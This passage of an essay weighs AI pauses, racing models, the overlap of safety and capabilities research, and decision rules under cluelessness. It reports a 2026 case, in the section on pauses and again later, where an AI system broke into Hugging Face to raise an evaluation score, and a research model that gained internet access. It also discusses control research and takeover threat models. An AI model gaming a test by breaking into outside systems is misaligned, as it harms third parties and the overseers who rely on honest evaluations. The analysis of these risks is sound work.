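Computing power can accumulate during a pause. Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that progress in chips and algorithms may continue, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, after a 12-month pause at the start, the 18-month stretch from automated software engineering to AI that outdoes the top human experts would take only about 11 months. The pause would delay the final system by about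 five months, and society would have less time to react to each step. Limiting the speed of the restart would prevent this.

Bostrom also worries that people will miss the chance to learn from weaker systems. During a pause, companies and regulators could keep learning from the failures of current products, but they couldn't learn about abilities that only later models would have.

Rivals limit how long one country can pause. In Gan's model, the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, so its progress slows as it catches up with a paused leader. It needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the final system. If the follower's program remains dangerous after that, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's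 safety progress, the chance after the pause would be 47 percent, which is a strong reason to publish safety research that rivals can use.

A pause could also change who holds power. Bostrom fears that the authorities might build a strong system of control to enforce one, which would make the future more totalitarian. An exemption for national security might move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Fast development can concentrate power too, if the winner's lead becomes decisive. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for slower development, is partly meant to prevent this, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

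Several items on Bostrom's list concern campaigns for a pause, not the pause itself. If a campaign fails and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. Campaigners may become violent, or AI companies may unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers. If a campaign succeeds too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they need it. A short pause may also turn into a permanent ban, or governments may sign an agreement and cheat.

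These are all plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of them conflict. For instance, a pause that hardens into a ban is not one that people abandon too soon. He also mentions that a failed campaign could lead to more money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it only weakly supports the view that pauses do more harm than good on average. Most of it does not apply to a safety grant.

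### Why companies race toward a shared disaster

Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to make competitors slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how this can happen when a disaster would hurt every competitor equally. Suppose two companies are about to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys it first, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 1,000. Otherwise, the first company gains 100 and the other gets nothing. Going first is worth −120 on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Going first is better by 80, and it would still be better by 80 if the catastrophe cost each company a million.

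This depends on the rival deploying a system that is just as dangerous. If holding back lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because the rival would feel less hurried, waiting would be worth −100 and would be the better choice. A larger catastrophe would then strengthen the case for waiting. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the competitors choose before the race begins. In that model, it can be stable for both to hold back if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

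Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and requiring the winner to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give the loser half, neither company would gain by going first. Tan argues that liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because developers can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be small enough for the courts to handle.

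More competitors can make an AI race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put more into speed, and existential risk rises. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An investor who starts another AI company could therefore raise the risk even if its staff and chips would otherwise have gone to existing companies. Merging companies would ease the race but also concentrate power.

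### How safety research speeds up AI

Training with human feedback is the clearest example of safety research that made AI more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The company used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money and many new competitors into AI.

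Nobody knows how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of this technique. If it arrives six months sooner, the earlier figures imply that the speed-up added about 0.45 percentage points of risk, so the technique would have to lower risk by at least that much in other ways to be worthwhile on safety grounds. But if companies would soon have found a similar method anyway, the original research is less responsible for both the speed-up and the safety benefits.

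Good measurements of the overlap between safety and capabilities research are hard to find. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) says that most research is probably a mixture of the two and that regulators would struggle to separate them. Its forecasts assume that safety research on 25 percent of a company's computing power advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent directly to capabilities research.

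Even so, Gan's model shows that the overlap is a minor objection to safety research today but would be a serious problem for a planned slowdown. In the model, a company at full speed spends 50 percent of its computing power on capabilities and 5 percent on safety. If five units of safety work advance capabilities as much as one unit of capability research, the safety work adds the equivalent of one percentage point to capability research. This makes progress about 1 percent faster, a gain of about five days over 18 months. But if regulators held capability research to 5 percent and required 25 percent for safety, the overlap would double the effective amount of capability research and make progress about 40 percent faster.

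Researchers could test the assumption by training the same model with and without a safety technique, then comparing how well the two versions do on unrelated tasks and how much customers would pay for each. A method for detecting deception might make little difference to either measure, while a method for making models follow long, complicated instructions might make a large difference. A donor who worries about speeding up AI progress can favor work like deception detection.

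Safety research can also speed up AI by reassuring people. Suppose a technique cuts a 5 percent risk in half, and the company responds by launching its system earlier. If each year of preparation would have lowered the risk by a fifth, the company would have to launch about three years earlier to cancel the benefit. False reassurance is much worse. If the technique doesn't work but persuades the company to launch a year early, the risk is 5 percent instead of the 4 percent it would have been after another year of preparation.

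Some people who join AI companies to work on safety later move to capabilities, or make the company more attractive to other talented people. The harm is probably smaller than it sounds. Suppose the industry has 10,000 capabilities researchers, an invented figure, and adding one speeds up progress by one part in 10,000. Over a year, that person would bring AI forward by 53 minutes and raise the risk by about 0.9 in a million. If 600 safety researchers cause the yearly fall in risk from 5 to 4 percent, each of them lowers it by about 17 in a million. A training program for safety researchers would then do more good than harm unless it sent about 19 people into capabilities for every one who stayed in safety.

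These are averages, and one more person in either field may achieve less than the average. But the two estimates depend on each other. If a year of preparation is valuable because safety researchers use it well, then the researchers are valuable too. Someone who thinks these researchers achieve almost nothing has little reason to worry about safety work that speeds up AI, unless the lost time would have helped in another way, such as letting governments prepare.

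### Pauses and pacing proposals in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. In July an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

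Tan predicts that small disasters will not stop a race, because the winner still takes everything. OpenAI's pauses are only slight evidence against this, since a leading company that stops for a week or two to fix a specific problem might not stop for a year while competitors continue.

Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause in frontier AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In a policy essay the same month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thinks stricter rules might be needed later, and that critics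 are likely to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Amodei considers the government's early actions at least a year behind the technology. Required tests would slow AI only if a model failed them or had to wait for them.

The AI Futures Project proposes direct limits for the United States:

- A temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers.
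- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all of the safety work, so any capability research they hid in it would help their competitors just as much.
- A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- A cap on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

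The group considers the risk cap the best option if the government does it well, partly because it slows development most when systems are most capable and can help with safety research. But the cap relies on subjective judgments, so a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked, whereas limits on computing power would treat every company alike.

Gan's race model casts doubt on the group's ranking. If only the leading country adopts the rules and the follower keeps racing, minimum shares that leave 5 percent for capability research lower the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 41 percent. The rule about older models instead raises it to 87 percent, and a monthly risk cap to 97 percent. That rule and the cap both slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. The AI Futures Project could reply that the cap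 should loosen if China speeds up, as its proposal allows.

The think tank IFP suggests a conditional version of pacing. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources toward spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Because this form of differential progress begins only after a threshold is crossed, it has little downside if the dangers never appear.

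Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, a far more ambitious proposal, as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote to explain the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. According to Gan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers during the pause.

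In Gan's model, a 24-month pause that both countries keep to lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 6.7 percent. But computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The agreement therefore needs more and more inspection, and in Gan's main example it stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about 32 months, still far short of the five years in Plan A.

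## Deciding when uncertain long-run effects should count

Speeding up AI, slowing it down and making it safer all have indirect effects that could last far longer than anyone can forecast. Greenblatt thought a longtermist should focus on these effects anyway, because the direct effect of a one-year speedup is so small, about one part in 10 billion of the resources civilization could reach.

This argument is about the size of the indirect effects, which Greenblatt could see going either way. He leaned toward delay, but thought this might depend on how well safety research and AI policy were going, and on whether it would be good for humans to keep control. When Barnett asked for an example of a larger effect, Greenblatt named the difference between humans holding power and AIs holding power as AI becomes superhuman. He thought this difference was obviously enormous, but did not try to settle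 which outcome was better.

A large effect in an unknown direction gives no reason to choose either action. If an acceleration grant were equally likely to add or remove a trillion future lives, its expected long-run effect would be zero, and saving one patient today would decide the matter. If the chances were 51 percent for adding them and 49 percent for removing them, the expected effect would be a gain of 20 billion lives, more than twice the number of people alive. A lot therefore depends on whether anyone can justify such a small difference in probability.

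Barnett asked which action would have the large effect, by what mechanism people could predictably bring it about, and why it would not fade. Another participant suggested that the first generation to build AGI has much more influence than the millionth generation over how many conscious AIs exist a trillion years from now. That is plausible, but it does not show whether a given grant would lead to more or fewer happy AIs. Barnett replied that his population effect also had a mechanism, and that anyone who dismissed it because effects fade would have to explain why the effect they proposed would not.

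### Barnett's near-term rule

Barnett judges AI policy mainly by its near-term effects, because he thinks they are the only ones people can predict reliably. He points out that researchers with plenty of data on housing still disagree about what a policy will do over 20 or 30 years. Almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

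Guthmann, commenting on the essay, objected that "you can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed." This is partly right. Barnett's estimate that a decade of delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths depends on what AI will do for medicine over several decades, as far ahead as the housing forecasts he distrusts. He could answer that technology has lengthened lives many times, while nobody has seen an AI takeover. But no past technology could outthink its makers, so that record is a weaker guide to advanced AI than to a new vaccine. Barnett himself argues that an AI capable of killing everyone could just as easily cure aging. Evidence that AI will become that capable should therefore raise estimates of both the benefits and the danger.

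The near-term rule also counts AI catastrophe, because a takeover in 2032 would kill people alive now. Someone who followed Barnett's rule but put the risk at 5 percent, well above Barnett's estimate, could easily favor safety research.

Guthmann's example of humans and chimpanzees suggests that broad outcomes can be easier to predict than details, even far into the future. It is easier to predict that humanity would still be extinct in 3035 if it died out in 2035 than to predict which chatbot will be most popular next year. A better rule would give weight to predictable effects, whenever they happen.

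However, a donor can be sure that extinction is permanent without knowing whether a particular grant makes it less likely. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Friederich's warning that efforts to prevent a lasting catastrophe may backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

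### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no good basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds in *Cluelessness* (2016). She thinks the simple kind is harmless but the complex kind is a real problem.

As an example of simple cluelessness, suppose a researcher joins a safety team instead of a capabilities team and takes a different train to work. Taking a different train can change who exists a thousand years later. One of those people might become a murderous dictator, but the other train might just as easily have led to one.

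The actual effects of taking one train rather than the other probably don't cancel out. If the choice of train changes 10,000 later events, each equally likely to save a life or end one, the net effect will typically be about 80 lives saved or lost. With a million events, it will be about 800. But the researcher has no reason to think either train is more likely to lead to the better total, so the expected difference is zero, and the choice of job can depend on other things.

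This reasoning uses a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman and many others reject the principle because the probabilities it gives can depend on how people list the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book might put the chance that it is red at 50 percent, by comparing red with not red, or at 10 percent, by listing ten colors. Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general law, but thinks it clearly works for comparing two actions when every story about one has an exact counterpart about the other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

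We face complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to think one action's distant effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think the alternative's will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

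Research on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have unintended goals, is a similar case. The research might stop an AI takeover, but it might also make companies complacent, so that they release systems they would otherwise have held back. It is much harder to see how not funding the research would make them complacent, so we can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

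Arepo, commenting on Tremlett and Aldred (2026), *Announcing*, which launched an essay competition about cluelessness, proposed giving effects that people know nothing about an expected value of zero and updating when they learn something. Anthony DiGiovanni, the philosophical researcher whose work the competition was about, answers that each discovery changes what people should expect about the effects they have not yet discovered. For example, a donor who learns that control research can make people complacent has some reason to suspect other hidden harms.

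Robi Rahman replied to *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni's summary of his own argument, that such a donor should simply update in the direction of the new information. DiGiovanni responded that the information points in several directions and that nobody knows how to combine them. Arepo's figure of zero is a reasonable starting point for an effect that nobody has imagined, but a poor estimate of the balance between several known but unmeasured effects, such as fewer takeovers and more complacency.

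### An intervention that changes sign

DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean both that people have not thought of some possible futures and that they can picture others only vaguely. For instance, "AIs with unintended goals take over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which humans keep 1 percent of the galaxies.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives an example in which AI control research could raise or lower the expected value of the future, depending on how good rule by benevolent humans would be. Suppose the research makes rule by unaligned AIs 2 percentage points less likely and rule by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, with most of the other point going to futures of zero value. If the AI future is worth 0.7 and the human one 2.0, the research adds 0.0058 to the expected value of the future. If the human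 future is worth only 0.2, the research subtracts 0.0122.

AI safety research can also backfire when human rule is clearly better. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, the AI future is worth 0.1, the benevolent human future is worth 0.6, and the research makes the AI future 0.2 percentage points less likely. If all of that probability shifts to the benevolent human future, the research raises expected value by 0.001. If four-fifths of it shifts instead to other outcomes worth −0.2 on average, which might include a terrible war, the research lowers expected value by about 0.0003.

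DiGiovanni made up these numbers to illustrate his claim that the evidence doesn't favor one set over another. They show that the sign *can* change, not that a well-informed person should take every row seriously. A reader who is confident that AIs would do worse than benevolent humans can reject the row in which AIs do more than three times as well, but the war is harder to dismiss.

Greaves and MacAskill think that no reasonable range of estimates would include one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified because it gives too little weight to the chance that the spending backfires and to possibilities nobody has thought of. Neither side has much direct evidence about how often safety spending backfires.

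### Five rules applied to one choice

How a donor should respond to a wide range of estimates depends on the decision rule. Suppose a donor can fund either a safety grant or the one-hour acceleration grant from earlier examples, which saves 3,500 patients. The donor's best guess is that choosing the safety grant lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten million, after accounting for the side effects of both grants. The true reduction could be twice as large, or the safety grant could instead raise the chance by one in ten million.

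A takeover would kill all eight billion people alive. The example also uses Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future people, with the 3 percent chance of persistence and the half-value AI future from earlier examples. On these figures, the loss would also include the equivalent of 1.5 trillion future lives. The table shows how many more lives the donor would save by choosing safety instead of acceleration.

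| Change in the chance of takeover | People alive now | Future people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 million lower | −1,900 | +300,000 | +298,100 |
| 1 in 10 million lower (best guess) | −2,700 | +150,000 | +147,300 |
| 1 in 10 million higher | −4,300 | −150,000 | −154,300 |

#### Plain expected value

A donor who maximizes expected value uses the best guess and funds safety. The break-even point is a reduction of about one in 430 million, so the best guess could be 40 times too high without changing the decision. This rule always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on a number that the donor more or less invented. Supporters reply that people have to act anyway, and that forecasters who commit to exact probabilities do better than those who stay vague. That reply has some force for events like next year's elections, but nobody can check forecasts of effects over thousands of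 years.

#### Ranges of probabilities

Another donor might keep the whole range of estimates instead of choosing one. Under the maximality rule, an option is acceptable unless another is better on every estimate in the range. The safety grant does better on two rows of the table and the acceleration grant on the third, so both are acceptable. Mogensen (2021), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that this rule is plausible and conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. He concludes that longtermists lack a compelling decision theory that takes the depth of their uncertainty seriously.

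DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that for now nobody can justify preferring any action to another based on its total effect on the world. He thinks people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe the replies that won the essay competition. Magnus Vinding objected that maximality lets a single outlying estimate overturn a strong case. He suggested measuring how much better one option is, for example by dividing the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In this example, with acceleration as the baseline, the safety grant would score about 0.3 and would need more than 1 to be better across the whole range. Jesse Clifton, a judge who also co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, doubted that anyone knows where such ranges begin and end.

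Elliott Thornley showed that a donor who can only estimate value as a range can still rule out some options. Suppose a third grant is worth 50,000 more lives than acceleration at the favorable end of the range and 100,000 fewer at the unfavorable end. Tossing a coin to choose between safety and acceleration would be worth about 149,000 more lives than acceleration at the favorable end and 77,000 fewer at the unfavorable end, which is better than the third grant at both ends. The donor therefore has a reason not to fund the third grant, but this does not help with the choice between safety and acceleration.

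#### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing," which means leaving out the people for whom nobody can tell which option is better. They use Mogensen's example of a donation that can either save a child from malaria or grant a sick child's wish, and value the first benefit at 10 and the second at 1. Once they include uncertain effects on the world's future resources, the malaria donation is worth anywhere from −60 to 15 and the wish is worth 6, so maximality allows either. Without those effects, the malaria donation is better.

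In the AI example, bracketing leaves out future people and favors acceleration by 1,900 to 4,300 lives. This is not a general argument for acceleration, because bracketing would favor safety if the safety grant lowered the chance of takeover by at least five in ten million, which would save 4,000 people alive now.

The rule has two versions, which can give different answers. Suppose one grant gives 1 unit of benefit to a living person and 10 units to one of two future people. A second grant gives 20 units to the other future person, but nobody knows which future person each grant would benefit. The second grant does more good either way, by 20 units to 11. But it is unclear which grant is better for either future person taken alone, so the "bottom-up" version excludes them both and favors the first grant. The "top-down" version uses the largest group for which the comparison is clear, which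 here is all three people, and so favors the second grant.

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version, and the judges saw merit in the idea that reasons to help come from individual people rather than from totals. Both versions can rank three options in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

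Near-term effects may be unclear too. The forum discussion *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that people might be unable to compare two actions even for a limited group if their understanding of the mechanisms is poor enough. For example, if a donor's estimate of takeover risk were so vague that safety research might save anywhere from none to 50,000 people alive now, leaving out the far future would not settle whether to fund safety research or faster AI progress.

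#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would ignore any outcome whose probability is below a cutoff, so that small chances of vast value cannot determine every decision. With a cutoff of one in a million, the safety grant's benefits count for nothing, even those to people alive now, and acceleration comes out ahead by 3,500 lives. This rule does not depend on cluelessness, because it would give the same answer if the donor knew the one-in-ten-million figure exactly.

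The result depends on whether the donor evaluates grants and patients individually or in groups. Ten thousand such safety grants together would lower the risk by one in a thousand, well above the cutoff. If the donor considered patients one at a time, the acceleration grant would also fall below the cutoff, because it gives each of eight billion people only about a one-in-2.3-million chance of being saved. Kollin and colleagues also note that some versions of the rule produce circular rankings, or lead the donor to choose an option that is worse than another however things turn out.

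#### Dividing the money

A donor who is unsure which moral view is right could give each a share of the budget. Someone 60 percent confident in total utilitarianism and 40 percent in a person-affecting view might put 60 percent of the money into safety and the rest into acceleration. If benefits are proportional to spending, this split means about 59,000 fewer expected lives than funding only safety, on the best guess. Counting only people alive now, it means about 1,600 fewer lives saved than funding only acceleration. If the donor also gives some weight to a view on which both grants are acceptable, they can use the other views to decide how to spend that view's share.

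This works well for a foundation with many grants to make. It is less useful to a researcher choosing between two full-time jobs or a government deciding whether to pause AI, because neither can take part of each option.

### When indirect effects should decide

No rule is best in every respect, but a reader can require enough evidence that most rules would give the same answer. An indirect long-run effect can reasonably decide between two actions if it meets four conditions. An indirect effect on people alive now doesn't have to meet these conditions, because it belongs in the near-term comparison.

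1. Somebody can name the mechanism. "AI might change everything" is too vague, whereas "this method catches models that hide their goals, so companies fix them before release" is something other people can check. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies a similar standard to AI takeover itself. He accepts that power would help AIs reach many goals, but argues that this does not show they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity for good. Money would help him too, and he does not rob banks. His evidence includes GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumors in order to speed up cancer research, which is weak, because a model may talk differently from how it acts. The AI system that broke into Hugging Face to raise a test score did pursue its goal too far, though that is a long way from ruling the world. Lewis, a critic of DiGiovanni, would reject this condition,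 because he thinks people's guesses about which action is better are at least slightly better than chance.

2. The direction survives reasonable changes of assumption. The donor should vary the value of an AI future, the chance of backfiring and the behavior of rivals, and see whether the same action still comes out ahead. In the example above, the safety grant fails this test. It would pass if the donor had good grounds to rule out the last row, perhaps because the researchers planned to publish a test that could only delay a release. People who maximize expected value would reject the condition, because for them only the average matters. DiGiovanni would accept it but doubts that any action now meets it. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, complains that it is unclear where to draw the line between knowing enough to trust a best guess and knowing too little.

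3. There is a reason for the effect to persist. Extinction or rule by AI might last for millions of years, while a company's current safety policy might not survive its next chief executive. Denkenberger would find the condition too strict, since he thinks even a one-in-a-billion chance that human control lasts leaves astronomical stakes. Barnett accepts it, and argues that nobody has shown that delaying AI would meet it.

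4. The effect is larger than the near-term difference, even on the least favorable estimate that the donor takes seriously. If that estimate were a one-in-100-million reduction in the chance of takeover, the safety grant would gain 15,000 future lives and save about 3,400 fewer people alive now, so it would pass. At one in a billion it would gain 1,500 and save about 3,500 fewer, so it would fail. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject this condition, because no number of future people could outweigh the patients. So would someone who ignores chances this small, or who thinks it wrong to let people die now for the sake of people who may never exist.

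## Working two comparisons from start to finish

A government or donor that decides to count some long-run effects still has to combine them with everything else. Two examples show how. In the first, a government chooses whether to delay advanced AI by a year. In the second, a foundation chooses whether to spend a fixed budget on safety research or on speeding up AI.

All the inputs are illustrative. Bostrom advised readers who questioned the figures in his paper on timing not to focus too much on the exact numbers from simple models, and the same applies here. The examples are more useful for finding which inputs matter and how much each would have to change to alter the decision.

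### Two long-run inputs

Let f be the share of the future's long-run value that an AI catastrophe would lastingly destroy. It depends on three estimates:

f = q + (1 − q) × s × (1 − w)

- q is the chance that the catastrophe ends civilization for good, leaving neither humans nor AIs to carry on.
- s is the chance that, if AIs do carry on, the difference between their rule and human rule persists.
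- w is the value of a future run by AIs, as a share of the value of a human one.

Suppose AIs always carry on, the difference has a 3 percent chance of persisting, and the AI future is worth half as much as the human one. Then f is 1.5 percent. If the chance of persistence is only 1 percent, f is 0.5 percent. Even a small q can raise f a great deal. If one AI catastrophe in a hundred ended civilization for good, f in the first case would rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

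Let d be the share of long-run value lost for each year of waiting. One part of d is the share of galaxies that pass out of reach that year, which is one in 5 billion by Ord's figures and one in 10 billion by Greenblatt's. The other part is the chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilization for good during the year. This chance includes only catastrophes that advanced AI would have prevented, because the rest would happen anyway.

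A delay could also make AI itself more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a careless government replaces a careful one, and that this would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points. Each year of delay then adds an expected 0.1 percentage points of AI risk. This should be subtracted from the delay's reduction in AI risk, not added to d, because an AI catastrophe destroys only the share f.

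### A year's delay

As in the main example for people alive now, suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and safety work lowers that risk by a fifth each year. In the earlier notation, p is 20 percent and k is about 0.22.

On average, launching now preserves 1 − fp of the best possible long-run future. For each year of waiting, the falling risk adds kfp, while the wait itself loses d(1 − fp). Waiting pays if

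kfp > d(1 − fp)

When fp is small, this is nearly the same as kfp > d. Solving for the risk gives a long-run form of the waiting rule:

p > d / (f(k + d))

Bostrom left the long-run analysis for future work, but Binder's model covers the case in which f is 100 percent.

| What a year of waiting loses (d) | Waiting pays if f is above | Best wait if f is 0.5% | Best wait if f is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
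| Galaxies only (1 in 5 billion) | 4 in a billion | 62 years | 86 years |
| 0.01% chance of another catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.6 years | 27 years |
| 0.1% chance | 2% | None | 17 years |
| 1% chance | 21% | None | 7 years |

With Greenblatt's smaller figure for lost galaxies, f would need to exceed only two parts in a billion. The figures for the longest waits assume the risk keeps falling by a fifth each year for decades, which is unlikely, so they mean little more than "a long time".

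The thresholds in the second column apply to the start of the wait, when the risk is falling fastest. Over the whole first year, the risk falls by four percentage points, from 20 to 16 percent. With a 0.01 percent background risk, a delay of exactly one year is therefore worthwhile if f is above 0.25 percent.

The results in the table depend heavily on the other dangers humanity faces. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. But the effect of a delay also depends on how fast the AI risk falls. If the AI risk were 50 percent and fell by only one part in 100,000 each year, waiting a year would reduce it by 0.0005 percentage points. If the background risk during that year were 0.01 percent,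 waiting would increase total risk, even though the AI risk would be 5,000 times the background risk.

The same paper warns that a delay could leave humanity facing synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology without a superintelligence to help. Those technologies are still developing, so d may grow during a long delay. For someone who sets f at 0.5 percent, a rise in the background risk from 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year would be enough reason to stop waiting.

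Barnett doubts that a delay would lower the risk much. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed problems and fixed them, not because anyone paused development. This is good evidence about failures that people survive and learn from, but weaker evidence about an AI takeover, which might leave no chance to try again. If he is right about AI, k is well below 0.22 for a delay. With f at 0.5 percent and a background risk of 0.01 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by about 10 percent a year.

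### A fixed budget

Now suppose a foundation has enough money either to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or to bring advanced AI forward by a week, but not both.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the safety work saves 8.2 million people alive now in expectation, while speeding up AI progress by a week saves at most 1.2 million, the number who die in a week. The safety work therefore saves about seven times as many people.

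In the long run, the safety work gains 0.1 percent of f. If the background risk is 0.01 percent a year, arriving a week sooner gains one fifty-second of that risk, or about two parts in a million. The safety work gains more if f is above about 0.2 percent, or above about 2 percent if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

These thresholds are close to those for the year's delay because the two trades are similar. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points instead of gaining a week works out to about 5 points for each year not gained, and in the first example the risk initially falls by about 4.5 points a year.

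The calculation so far assumes that launching a week sooner doesn't change the risk. But if the risk is falling as it does in the first example, launching a week sooner loses a week of safety progress and raises the risk by almost 0.09 percentage points. Acceleration would then save at most 1.2 million patients and lose about 7 million lives in expectation. The value of f at which safety is the better choice in the long run would fall to about 0.1 percent. A foundation that believes a delay would make AI safer has to include this effect when it considers acceleration.

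The 0.1 points is the hardest number to justify. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that Jones's modeling supports spending at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. In some scenarios, it supports spending more than 20 percent. Jones says he can't tell exactly what the right amount is, only that it is far more than anyone spends now.

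At Clancy's value for a year of life, spending $310 billion would be worthwhile for Americans alive today if it made an AI catastrophe that killed them all 0.008 percentage points less likely. That is less than a tenth of the reduction assumed here. But this calculation gives no evidence that the money would reduce the risk by even 0.008 points.

### Three readers

The next table shows both examples for three readers. The first counts only people alive now. The other two count the whole future, with f set at 0.5 percent for the second and zero for the third. The table assumes a background risk of 0.01 percent a year and leaves out any effect of the week's acceleration on AI risk.

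| Reader | A year's delay | The fixed budget | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only people alive now | Wait (best wait 8.5 years) | Safety, by about 7 to 1 | Delay: a starting risk below 3%, or k below 0.027. Budget: a risk cut below 0.015 points |
| Sets f at 0.5% | Wait (best wait 3.6 years) | Safety, by about 2.6 to 1 | Delay: a background risk above 0.022% a year. Budget: one above 0.026% |
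| Sets f at zero | Launch now | Acceleration | Either case: f above about 0.2% |

The first reader is more cautious than the second, even though the second cares about billions of years of future life, because the first would lose a larger share of what they value in a catastrophe. The first reader would lose everyone they count, so they will accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. The second expects AIs to carry on and thinks a catastrophe would destroy only half a percent of the future's value, but that another year of background risk threatens all of it. That reader needs a reduction of about two points to accept the same delay.

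If only the death rate changed, it would have to exceed 5.7 percent a year, more than seven times today's rate, to reverse the first reader's verdict on delay. Medical progress without superintelligence would make that reader even more willing to wait. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

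The fixed-budget comparison is more sensitive to how many people a catastrophe would kill. If a catastrophe would kill fewer than about one person in seven, acceleration would save more of the people alive now than safety research would, assuming advanced AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived.

Both of the second reader's verdicts would reverse if the background risk were 0.03 percent a year instead of 0.01 percent, and nobody can measure that risk precisely enough to tell those two figures apart. This reader would learn more from better estimates of the danger from pandemics and nuclear war than from a better estimate of how many galaxies are becoming unreachable.

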